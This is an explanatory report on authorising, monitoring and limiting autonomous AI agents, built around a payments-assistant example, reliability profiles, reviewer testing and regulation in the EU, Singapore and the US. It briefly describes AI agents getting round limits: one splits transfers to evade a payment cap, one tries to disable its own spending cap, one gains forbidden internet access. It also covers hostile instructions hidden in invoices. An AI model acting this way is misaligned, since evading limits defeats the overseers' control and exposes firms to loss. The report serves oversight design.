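| Autonomous | Whether software enforces the limits; behaviour after a fault; recovery; results over repeated runs | Every forbidden payment blocked; every fault ends in the safe state with correct records; 15,000 clean runs, or fewer if the limits stop most unsafe payments | The firm, in its own environment, and ideally an independent assessor |

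**Chat.** The Profile is of little help with chat because it covers operational reliability and leaves matters such as fairness and consumer protection to other frameworks. A T0 Profile would not show, for example, how the model responds to a supplier in despair. The firm can rely partly on the developer's harmful-content tests, because they concern requests that any user might make. Accuracy depends on the firm's own invoices, so the firm needs to test it on them. If the model explains 300 invoices without a wrong amount or date, and they are varied enough to count as independent, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

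Hsu and colleagues assign no fallback at T0 because the person does the work. But an employee who copies the model's figure without opening the invoice provides no more protection than a clerk who approves without reading. The firm could test whether employees check what the model tells them by giving them a few wrong explanations and recording how many they act on.

**Human-in-the-loop.** To qualify for T2, a deployment needs more than a setting that holds every payment for approval. Hsu and colleagues also want the approval log to show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows that they consistently accept proposals reflexively, the deployment counts as T3, whatever its settings. This rule reflects evidence that approvers tire, and it prevents a firm from claiming the safety of review just because it has installed an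 approval button.

Each indicator in the log can be misleading. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 16.3 seconds with the shortest description of an action, so a clerk whose median is two seconds is probably not reading. But a slow clerk may have been on the phone rather than reading. Rejections are even harder to interpret, because even a perfect clerk would seldom have reason to reject a payment.

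*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) treats a low rejection rate as evidence that an agent needs less review, whereas Hsu and colleagues treat it as a possible sign that nobody is reviewing. Kang's framework sets three levels of human oversight for agents that write code in regulated firms. A firm may relax oversight after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments with no anomalies, if reviewers have rejected less than 5% of the agent's work and the compliance department agrees. Both a perfect reviewer and an inattentive one would meet the rejection condition, and so would the users of Claude Code, who reject 3% of permission requests. Twenty clean deployments are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. Kang does propose tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change the work, which would expose some inattentive reviewers. Like the Profile, his framework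 has not been tested in production.

A more direct test is to plant errors, which Hsu and colleagues call habituation testing. The firm occasionally inserts a materially wrong proposal, records whether the reviewer stops it, and intercepts it before it can take effect. A few planted errors can expose a very poor reviewer. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would miss at least three out of five about 98% of the time, while one who catches 90% would do so less than 1% of the time. Confirming that a reviewer is good takes many more planted errors. To be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least 90%, the firm needs 29 with no misses, or 46 with one miss.

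Planting errors may also make the clerk more alert. If the firm plants 29 errors in a month that already contains 20 unsafe payments, she meets more than twice as many errors as usual. If this does keep her alert, her measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continues. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. They also call for labour protections, since a manager could use the results to punish clerks for a badly designed screen.

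A deployment can drop to T3 without having passed the tests for T3. The approval agent stops at every payment, so it may never have had to recognise which payments need attention. If the clerk approves by reflex and the agent can't tell a risky payment from a routine one, nobody is checking for errors. The firm should then treat the deployment as unprofiled until it has fixed the clerk's review or tested whether the agent asks for help when it needs to.

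**Human-on-the-loop.** At T3, safety depends on the handover from the agent to the person. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, what information it passes on, whether it preserves the state of the task, and what it does until the person takes over. They also propose measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and then to regain competent control. These two times need separate measurements because a clerk may click on an alert within five seconds but need three minutes to work out which invoice it concerns and what is wrong with it. An agent that releases a payment every ten seconds would send 18 payments in those three minutes.

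The share of unsafe payments stopped is roughly the rate at which the agent asks about them multiplied by the rate at which the clerk then stops them. Suppose the agent asks for help with 200 of the 10,000 payments each month, including 16 of the 20 unsafe ones. If the clerk stops 76% of those 16, the rate that reviewers reached with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, about 12 unsafe payments are stopped and 8 go out. For only two to go out, both rates have to be about 95%. To show with 95% confidence that either rate is at least that high, the firm would need 59 planted cases without a miss.

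The number of requests matters too. In this example, 184 of the 200 requests concern safe payments, and if the agent asked about everything, the clerk would again have 10,000 approval decisions to make.

**Autonomous.** Because there is no reviewer, the evidence has to come from the agent and its software. Testers should try to make the agent send forbidden payments and check that the harness or the bank blocks every one. They should also create faults. Hsu and colleagues' list of situations to test includes conflicting instructions, outdated records, hostile text in outside material, and failures of tools, data or networks. For the overnight agent, a tester could cut the connection to the bank halfway through a batch, then check that the agent stops, records which payments went out, and sends none of them twice when it restarts.

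Evidence for T4 should cover the whole sequence of halting a dangerous action, limiting the damage, preserving important data, rolling back changes and recovering fully. Rollback is of limited use here because Hsu and colleagues class moving money as irreversible. The agent's safe state therefore has to hold doubtful payments before they are sent, and its recovery test has to include what the firm does about a payment already sent.

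Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 deployment with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable human fallback. In the payments example, suppose the overnight agent's bank credential blocks payments to unlisted accounts, which stops 16 of the 20 unsafe payments. The remaining four would cost the firm £16,000 a month. Without that block, a clerk who catches 13.6% of unsafe payments would leave a monthly loss of £69,120.

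In that comparison, only the overnight agent has the software limit. If the firm adds the same clerk to the limited system, the expected loss falls again, to about £13,800. The argument therefore supports building and testing limits, but it is a weak reason to remove a person from a system that already has them. The case for removing the person is stronger if the clerk's presence leads the firm to raise the cap or neglect the safe state. No one has yet compared the safety of real T3 and T4 deployments.

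Effective limits also reduce how much testing the agent needs. If the credential reliably stops 80% of unsafe payments, the firm can accept an agent that proposes an unsafe payment 0.1% of the time. Showing this takes about 3,000 clean runs instead of 15,000. The firm would first have to confirm the 80% figure by testing the credential against realistic frauds, including payments to a listed supplier for the wrong amount, which the credential would not block.

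### Conditions that no average can offset

An agent that prepares 99.9% of payments correctly might also have once tried to switch off its own spending cap, and an average score would hide that attempt. Hsu and colleagues therefore set floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. If the agent fails one, the firm cannot issue the Profile. Their sample Profile for a coding agent has three floors: no attempt at a catastrophic action, no unrecoverable failure in the state of its tools, and a score above a set threshold for recognising when it has left its tested domain. For an agent that investigates possible financial crime, any invented fact in a case summary is a failure.

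The draft gives no figure for the mandatory threshold and leaves open how often to repeat a test. If no forbidden attempts are allowed, an agent that makes one in every 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of passing a test of 50 runs, but only a 5% chance of passing one of 3,000. A firm that wants its agent to pass therefore has a reason to test it less. The firm or its regulator should fix both the number of runs and the condition for passing before testing starts.

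### Who stands behind the evidence

Two firms could make the same claim on very different evidence, so each Profile also states a level of assurance:

- At Level 1, the firm compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- At Level 2, the firm tests the agent in its own environment.
- At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests and signs a report.

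The firm can reach a different level for each of the four parts of its claim, but the headline level is the lowest of the four. Suppose an independent assessor has tested the payment cap and the other controls, and the firm has run its own tests of the agent's actions and setting, but the firm has only a written policy as evidence that the clerk reviews payments. The headline level is then Level 1. This rule stops a firm from using an expensive test of its software to make its human review look equally well tested.

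Even at Level 3, the assessor needs the firm's own approval logs, because a test with other reviewers cannot show how this firm's clerks behave. Benchmarks, in which an assessor runs agents from several firms in one shared test environment with hidden tasks, have a separate label. Their results can be used to compare firms, but they do not raise the level, because the shared environment differs from each firm's own.

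Level 1 could mislead readers who overlook the label, because "T2, Level 1" means only that the firm believes a person reviews each action. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Their main remedy is to treat claims without evidence as unprofiled, and they want pilot projects to test whether that is enough. They have not yet settled who would qualify as an independent assessor.

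The first planned test of the Profile is whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. The in-house tests would count as a success if they turned up things that surprised the institutions, such as controls that exist on paper but no one has configured. Until these trials take place, a firm can use the Profile as a checklist but can't assume that a deployment with a good Profile will have fewer incidents.

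### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

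Article 14 does not specify how to determine whether oversight is effective. It sets no minimum catch rate or maximum response time, and it does not require anyone to test reviewers with planted errors. A provider could supply a clear screen and a working stop button to a firm whose reviewers miss most errors.

The article requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this requirement hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is also a weak remedy, given the earlier finding that complacency affects experts as well as beginners.

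These duties do not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the EU postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (3 December 2026) gives the same start dates.

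Legal 500 doesn't list paying suppliers among the high-risk uses, so the payments assistant would probably not be high-risk. It might be if the firm also used it to decide which sole traders could get credit.

A technical standard could supply the missing measure. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on human oversight (*General FAQ*), but the first standard to gain official status under the Act covers quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). A European draft on transparency and human oversight exists, and in March Serbia's standards institute approved a project to adopt it (ISS, 2026). The draft's scope includes requirements as well as guidance, and those requirements could in principle include a test of reviewers.

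On one point, European practice may come close to the Profile's rule about reflexive approval. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft guidance from the Commission on which systems count as high-risk. For software used in employment decisions, this depends mainly on how much the system actually influences the decision, and giving a person the formal last word does not necessarily take the software out of the high-risk class. But the guidance covers only which systems the duties apply to and does not test whether the person catches errors.

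The law is stricter about some harmful content. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. William Fry explains that the ban can cover general-purpose tools if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks safeguards that reliably prevent it. Under the Act's recitals, safeguards should demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. This is still not a numerical threshold, but it means that a provider's safeguards have to work. Article 14 contains no comparable test for a human reviewer.

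### Singapore's framework

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May and June. The framework adapts Feng and colleagues' scale into four levels of human involvement. At the level with the least involvement, the agent works without approval and people may audit its actions afterwards. Like Feng and colleagues' Level 5, this level covers both agents that someone is watching and agents that nobody is watching.

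The January version asked organisations to identify significant checkpoints that need human approval, such as irreversible actions. It also recommended regular audits of whether human oversight stays effective, which goes further than Article 14. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government's announcement, justifies the audits by people's tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. In the May revision, IMDA added advice to monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

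These measures are useful, but they are indirect evidence, like the approval times and rejections in the Profile. The framework's summary gives no pass mark for the audits.

In a case study on deploying OpenClaw, the agent that AISI tested in April, IMDA advises firms to enforce approval through the system where possible rather than rely on instructions, which an agent may bypass or forget. It also recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to check that the restrictions and the approval step work. For the payments assistant, such a test would show that the harness holds a payment until the clerk answers, but not whether she would notice an altered account number.

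In another case study, the software company Dayos chose a mode for each type of IT request by scoring how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could feasibly review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA's account does not give error rates from the audits or say how often engineers catch bad fixes, so it does not show how well the modes work.

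The July 2026 reference model from Singapore's financial regulator, described by Hsu and colleagues, checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action takes effect. These checks could supply much of the evidence for autonomous use, because each one either blocks a forbidden action or fails to.

### Who counts as a reviewer

California's rules on automated decisions, which apply to the businesses they cover from 1 January 2027, set more detailed requirements for the reviewer. As Glassman (2026) summarises them in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*, a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who sees only an "approve" button would not qualify, nor would one who has to ask a manager before refusing a payment.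 Even a reviewer who meets these requirements can miss most errors late in a long shift.

According to Kang, the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI to approve deposits, withdrawals or transfers. He maps the policy to records such as the reviewer's identity, the time of the review and the reasons for the decision. An auditor could use these records to confirm that a review took place, but would need to plant errors or have the same cases reviewed again to find out how good the review was.

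### What US agencies require

American banks have less guidance on agents. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies issued SR 26-2, guidance on managing the risks of the models banks use. Hsu and colleagues report that it excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices. Banks still have to manage the risks of an agent, but this guidance does not specify what they should show before letting it act. Hsu and colleagues think this leaves a gap that the Profile could begin to fill. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the exclusion is a matter of record.

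The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risk. Hsu and colleagues point out that it sets no metric or threshold and includes no concept of an agent's autonomy. NIST's newer work on agents concentrates on security evaluations, how agents identify themselves and get authorisation, and how they work with other systems. In March 2026 NIST published an account of why deployed AI systems are difficult to monitor. The work on agents should help a firm prove which agent sent a payment and on whose authority, but the priorities that Hsu and colleagues list do not include a measure of how well people supervise agents.

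Weapons policy is older and in some respects stricter, but it has the same imbalance. Testers can check on a range whether a weapon meets Directive 3000.09's time limit on engagements and whether its safety features still work after a change. The directive gives them no comparable way to measure the judgment of the commander who decided to deploy it.

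## How permission to act is granted, limited and withdrawn

After a deployment meets its acceptance criteria, someone has to turn the test results into a permission with definite limits and an end date. Several proposals published in 2026 cover parts of this work. Together they suggest eight steps:

1. Describe the deployment, including the versions of the model and harness, the tools, the credentials and the supervision.
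2. Sort the agent's possible actions by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Set a level of autonomy for each class of action, not one level for the whole agent.
4. Build the limits into software.
5. Name a person who is accountable for what the agent does.
6. Set an expiry date, and list the changes that end the permission sooner.
7. Monitor both the agent and its reviewers.
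8. Raise, lower or withdraw permissions as the evidence changes.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) puts most of these decisions into one table for security teams. Each row covers one workflow and records how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who is accountable, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and which events or date reopen the decision. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which only 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally without one.

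*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, requires a named human owner for every AI output at every level of autonomy. Bara argues that if accountability rests with a process instead of an individual, nobody has enough incentive to keep checking. At the higher levels of autonomy, the owner may confirm that the monitoring worked instead of reviewing each output.

### Sorting actions by consequence

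Hsu and colleagues, who proposed the Agent Reliability Profile, sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. The last column shows how the classes apply to the payments assistant.

| Class | Kind of action | Can anyone undo it? | Payments example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Nothing to undo | Open an invoice |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Nothing to undo | Compare the invoice with the order |
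| A3 | Draft for a person | Fully | Fill in a payment form |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Fully | Refer an odd invoice to a manager |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Yes | Add a note to a supplier's file |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally | Partly | Close a disputed invoice |
| A7 | Communicate with outsiders | With difficulty | Email a supplier |
| A8 | Make a bounded transaction | Partly | Schedule a payment that the firm can still cancel |
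| A9 | Move funds | No | Release a payment |
| A10 | File with a regulator | No, and it has legal effect | Submit a tax return |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | No, and it adds further risk | Raise the agent's own payment cap |
| A12 | Delegate or create agents | It multiplies what the agent can do | Give another agent the bank credential |

A permission has to list the classes the agent may use and those it may not. Ranked by class alone, an agent that reads files unsupervised all night is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a clerk to approve with one click. Access to sensitive data can reverse that ranking, so Hsu and colleagues record such access separately.

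A firm should class an action by the worst consequence it makes possible, not by the type of tool. For example, changing a supplier's bank details looks like an A5 action because it edits an internal record that someone can change back. But every payment sent to the new account in the meantime is irreversible. The permission also needs limits on amounts, because the scale puts a £40 payment and a £400,000 payment in the same class.

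### An authorisation record for the payments assistant

Each of the four versions of the payments assistant had a single mode of supervision. If the firm sets permissions by class of action, it can combine several modes in one agent. The limits in the record below are invented.

| Action | Permission | Limits built into software |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records, and compare them (A1, A2) | Autonomous | Read-only credential for purchasing records |
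| Draft payments, and emails to suppliers (A3) | Autonomous, but only a person can send the emails | No tool for sending email |
| Release payments on invoices of up to £500 (A9) | A clerk watches and can stop them | Listed suppliers and accounts only; at most £1,000 per supplier per week and £40,000 a day in total; the harness holds payments when the clerk signs out |
| Release payments on larger invoices (A9) | A clerk approves each one | The approval covers one payee, account, amount and date, and lapses after 24 hours |
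| Change a supplier's bank details | Never | No credential that can edit them |
| Change its own permissions, or create agents (A11, A12) | Never | No tool or credential for either |

The rest of the record would contain:

- the exact deployment, and the test results that support each row
- the accountable person, here the head of accounts, and a deputy
- an expiry date one month away, which is the period in Hsu and colleagues' sample Profiles
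- the changes that end the permission sooner
- the safe state, in which the agent holds all unsent payments and lists those already sent
- the people who can stop the agent, which should include every clerk.

Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, would probably object to the third row. The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) reports him as saying that users should never give agents standing access to anything where they could do irreversible damage. A standing permission to release even £500 payments breaks that rule. The firm answers that the caps limit the damage, since an overcharging supplier could take at most £1,000 a week without a clerk's approval.

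The firm can also use the record to limit the cost of supervision. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 monthly payments are for invoices of up to £500. Of the 20 unsafe payments, ten are among these and average £100, while the other ten average £7,900. Suppose also that a clerk catches 76% of the unsafe payments in each group and takes 33.2 seconds per review, the median time with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Reviewing the small payments would take about 65 hours a month and save £760, or less than £12 for each hour of work. Reviewing the 3,000 larger payments would take 28 hours and save about £60,000.

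This calculation assumes that the clerk watching the small payments stops none of them and that fraudsters do not respond to the cap. If fraudsters learn of the cap, they have a reason to send invoices for £495, so the firm would have to watch for a cluster of amounts just below the limit.

### Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

An agent can get round a cap on single payments by splitting a larger payment, as a model in Yu and colleagues' experiment did when it made two $1,000 transfers. The agent may have no bad intent. It may have learned to finish its tasks and treat the cap as an obstacle. In the record, the £500 threshold applies to the whole invoice, so paying a £4,500 invoice in nine parts would still need approval. If the supplier splits the invoice instead, the weekly limit stops the third £500 payment.

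*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the permission as a whole. Whoever authorises an agent must consider the order of its actions, which actions happen at the same time, and the total amount at risk. In the paper's fictional example of a personal banking assistant, the client approves each payment on the bank's own screen, and the approval covers only that exact payee, account, amount, currency and date. Any change requires a new approval. If the connection fails after the bank has accepted a payment, the system checks the payment's status before trying again, so that it does not pay twice.

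The most developed public framework for such checks is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed it with banks and technology firms and published it in July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that take actions themselves, such as initiating payments or submitting trading orders. Before an action takes effect, software checks the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's own controls and the risk thresholds. The software then determines what happens to the action and records the decision in a log that reveals any tampering.

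For the payments assistant, SAFR would allow a payment of £300 to a listed supplier, refer one of £3,000 to the clerk, and block an attempt to edit bank details. It would enforce the rules set out in an authorisation record. Hsu and colleagues describe their Profile and run-time controls as two halves of one mechanism, because nobody outside the firm can inspect limits that exist only in its software, and written limits have no effect unless they are enforced.

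SAFR is voluntary, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that the regulator has released open-source software that firms can use to experiment with the framework. No one has yet measured how much harm the checks prevent, and a forged invoice for £300 from a listed supplier would pass all of them.

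A bank that receives a payment instruction can add a check that does not depend on the firm's software. The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank identify which agent is calling, whom it represents, what it may do, and where it comes from. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that the regulator's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced the protocol in November 2026 and advised consumers not to share their passwords with agents in the meantime. A bank that receives only a valid password cannot tell an agent from its user or know what the agent is allowed to do.

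MAS also plans a trial of agents that manage company funds and make payments. According to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, a company would set the mandate for an agent managing its funds, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction. Under this arrangement, a mistake in the payment firm's harness would not by itself remove the cap.

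### Limits that suit one agent but not several

Permissions that look sensible separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the firm's purchasing department has an agent that may update supplier records but cannot pay anyone, while the payments agent may pay listed suppliers but cannot edit their records. Together, the two agents can add a fraudster's account and send money to it. Caps have a similar problem, because ten agents with a daily limit of £40,000 each can send £400,000 a day.

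Most of the 2026 proposals acknowledge this problem but don't fully solve it. Hsu and colleagues want a firm to record any action that several agents can complete together, along with the points at which a person or program could stop it, and to test the agents as one system. Bara leaves chains of agents out of his framework because he fears nobody would be accountable for the result. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example from ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Four specialised agents that find and repair gaps in drilling data each rated as a "junior operator", but the combined system rated as a "senior operator" because it could break a goal into parts and coordinate the work.

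Writing a separate record for every agent becomes impractical when employees can build their own. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its staff are building agents. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose approving the shared platform first, with a maximum level of autonomy that its software enforces on every agent. Each agent's own record can then be short. However, a fault in the platform affects every agent on it, so a breach of the maximum would void all their approvals at once.

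### Raising and lowering the level

The proposals disagree most about how an agent should gain permissions.

| Proposal | What raises the level | What lowers it | Basis so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara, February | 3, 5 and then 8 work cycles with few errors and no critical ones | A critical error, too many errors in two cycles running, or too little capacity for review | An imagined software team |
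| Zheng and colleagues, July | A new decision, up to the system's assessed capability | A new decision when conditions change | Two systems in use, described without error rates |
| Cuneo and colleagues, September | A new decision for each expansion | A protective response, which can be immediate | A fictional bank |
| Shajari, November | New evidence, up to a fixed ceiling | Evidence that has expired or no longer applies | Tests in a simulated trading system |

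Bara makes promotion slow and demotion fast because he expects pressure for productivity to push autonomy upwards. With the two-week cycles in his example, an agent would need at least 32 weeks to move from the lowest of his four levels to the highest. Any team member can lower an agent's level without formal approval. That rule might have helped at OpenAI in May 2026, when a team noticed an agent's forbidden internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

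Counting successful cycles is a weak test when each cycle contains few tasks. If a team gives the agent three tasks of one type per cycle, five perfect cycles cover only 15 tasks, which is still compatible with a failure rate of 18%. The payments agent would handle thousands of payments in the same time, but its record would mean little if nobody checked the payments. Cuneo and colleagues point out that an absence of incidents is evidence only if monitoring could have detected one.

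Bara also requires a person to review work before it goes out if an error could have high financial, legal or safety consequences, however good the agent's record. If the consequences would be moderate, reviewers can move to checking only a sample of a proven agent's work. Besides limiting losses, a £500 cap might therefore move small payments from the high category to the moderate one.

Zheng and colleagues are concerned that firms give a system autonomy because it is capable. They rate capability and allowed autonomy separately, each on five levels, and treat capability only as an upper limit on autonomy. ExxonMobil runs a drilling-data system one level below that limit, with a person supervising, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. A second system, which helps engineers interpret field reports, could carry out tasks but may only give advice, because engineers often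 cannot reverse a wrong decision about equipment once it is installed in a well.

Under this scheme, a firm can raise or lower the permission without reassessing capability. This saves work and is reasonable when the firm lowers the permission, but raising it still requires the tests for the new mode, because the old capability rating does not show how the system behaves without a supervisor. Zheng and colleagues do not specify a threshold for raising the permission, such as a number of clean runs.

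Cuneo and colleagues use five "risk-aligned independence levels", which run from presenting information to coordinating broad tasks under supervision. Each level summarises a detailed list of permitted actions and limits, and the list takes precedence. A firm can narrow or suspend a permission immediately to protect itself, but an accountable person must approve every expansion. A firm that reuses an approved design elsewhere needs new permission, although some of the test evidence may still apply.

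*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes letting software adjust an agent's permissions continuously. A person sets an upper limit, and within it the agent may do only what current evidence supports. Evidence can expire, or it can stop applying because circumstances have changed. For example, if a firm's bank warned of a wave of forged invoices, the software could require approval for every payment until the wave had passed or the firm had repeated its tests.

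Shajari also deals with approvals that go out of date before they take effect. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new number. If the agent receives permission for a trade under number 41 and its limits are reduced while the trade waits in a queue, the current number becomes 42. The software that submits the trade then rejects it because the numbers don't match, and the agent has to request permission again. An approved payment can also go out of date in a queue, so the check should happen when the money is sent.

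Shajari's tests show that the software can follow these rules in one simulated trading system, but not that it reduces harm. Automatic recovery also lets anyone who can falsify the evidence restore the agent's permissions, a risk that a human decision does not carry. The firm could reduce permissions automatically but require a person to approve each increase, which would combine the speed of Shajari's approach with the caution of Cuneo and colleagues' approach.

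### Replacing the model

Some changes should end a permission immediately. Hsu and colleagues include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, new access, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, and a change of model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour. In their example, a bank uses an agent to handle payments that have gone wrong. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends its approval until it has retested the agent, and the responsible committee can see the suspension the same day.

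If the payments firm replaces its model but keeps the harness, tools and credentials, the simplest course is to leave the old model working under its existing record while the new one processes copies of the same invoices.

| Permission | Status for the new model | What the firm retests |
|---|---|---|
| Read, compare and draft | Copies only, and nobody uses the drafts | Accuracy on 300 varied invoices; response to instructions hidden in invoices |
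| Release payments on invoices of up to £500 | Lapsed | About 2,100 clean test payments; requests for help; behaviour after a fault |
| Release larger payments with approval | Lapsed | Whether clerks catch 29 planted errors with the new model's notes on the screen |
| Change bank details or permissions, or create agents | Still forbidden | New attempts to get past the blocks |

The firm needs to retest the clerks because the new model may explain its mistakes more persuasively. The earlier tests of the caps and the bank credential are still mostly valid, since those limits work outside the model. But a more capable model may find a way around the limits that the old one missed, so the firm should attack them again.

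The 2,100 clean payments would show, with 95% confidence, that the new model proposes unsafe small payments no more often than the assumed ten in 7,000. A model that made errors at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing, so the firm needs a better model or a larger test that allows a few failures.

All this takes time, and a vendor may withdraw the old model before the firm has finished. The clerks would then have to make the payments themselves. A firm can reduce the delay by keeping its test invoices ready and retesting only what a change affects. If the assistant in Cuneo and colleagues' example starts receiving bills from a new source, the bank has to repeat its tests for hostile instructions and privacy, but it can reuse its evidence about approvals as long as the payment process is the same. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which changes need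 a full retest.

The permission also needs an expiry date, because a list of changes cannot deal with a change that nobody notices, such as a supplier's new invoice software. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option in which approval ends every few days unless the firm renews it with fresh information. A very short period could defeat the purpose, because a manager who renews 50 permissions every Friday may read them no more carefully than a clerk reads approval prompts.

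### Who issues the approval

In all four proposals for changing levels, the organisation that benefits from an agent can also approve it. Under the autonomy certificates proposed with the operator-to-observer scale, a third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would make this decision. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. A change to the agent's model, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

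A certificate would make it harder for a developer to overstate how much its agent consults people. It would be less useful to the payments firm, because it would not cover the firm's own clerks and its single maximum level would not distinguish reading an invoice from paying it. A certifier paid by developers would also have an incentive to be lenient. The firm could accept a certificate as evidence about the product but still write its own record and have an outside assessor check the riskiest rows.

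### California's permits for automated vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has for years tied automated vehicle permits to the mode of use, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment for public use. Permits also carry conditions. The deployment permit that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received in 2021 allowed it to operate only on certain San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour.

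The DMV later withdrew permission from Cruise in stages. In August 2023, after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its driverless fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but left its permit for testing with a driver in force.

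Because the permits were separate, the DMV had an option between doing nothing and banning Cruise. It could require a human driver in the cars again, much as the payments firm could return small payments to a clerk for approval. It could also act against Cruise without stopping Waymo, a competitor with its own permits. This does not prove that staged permits reduce injuries, since nobody can observe what would have happened in California without them.

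The case also shows how much a regulator depends on what a developer tells it. One ground for the suspension was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the company had at first shown it video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. In a 2024 criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. A regulator of software agents would need direct access to logs, preferably ones the developer cannot edit.

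Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, but it caused further injury because the car had misjudged what had happened. A payments agent could make a similar mistake if it responded to a fault by cancelling and reissuing a batch the bank had already paid. Testers therefore have to check the safe state both when a connection fails and when the agent has wrong information about its situation.

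Other parts of the regime for driverless cars are harder to apply to AI agents. A car has a number plate, and a crash on a public street usually has witnesses, but a misdirected payment may be visible only to the firm and its bank. An agent's working conditions can also change faster than a city's streets, because a firm can give it a new tool in an afternoon. Unlike ordinary traffic, fraudsters deliberately search for an agent's weaknesses. Cruise could take its cars off the road, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Only the firms that run those copies, and the banks and other services that accept their instructions, can withdraw permission.
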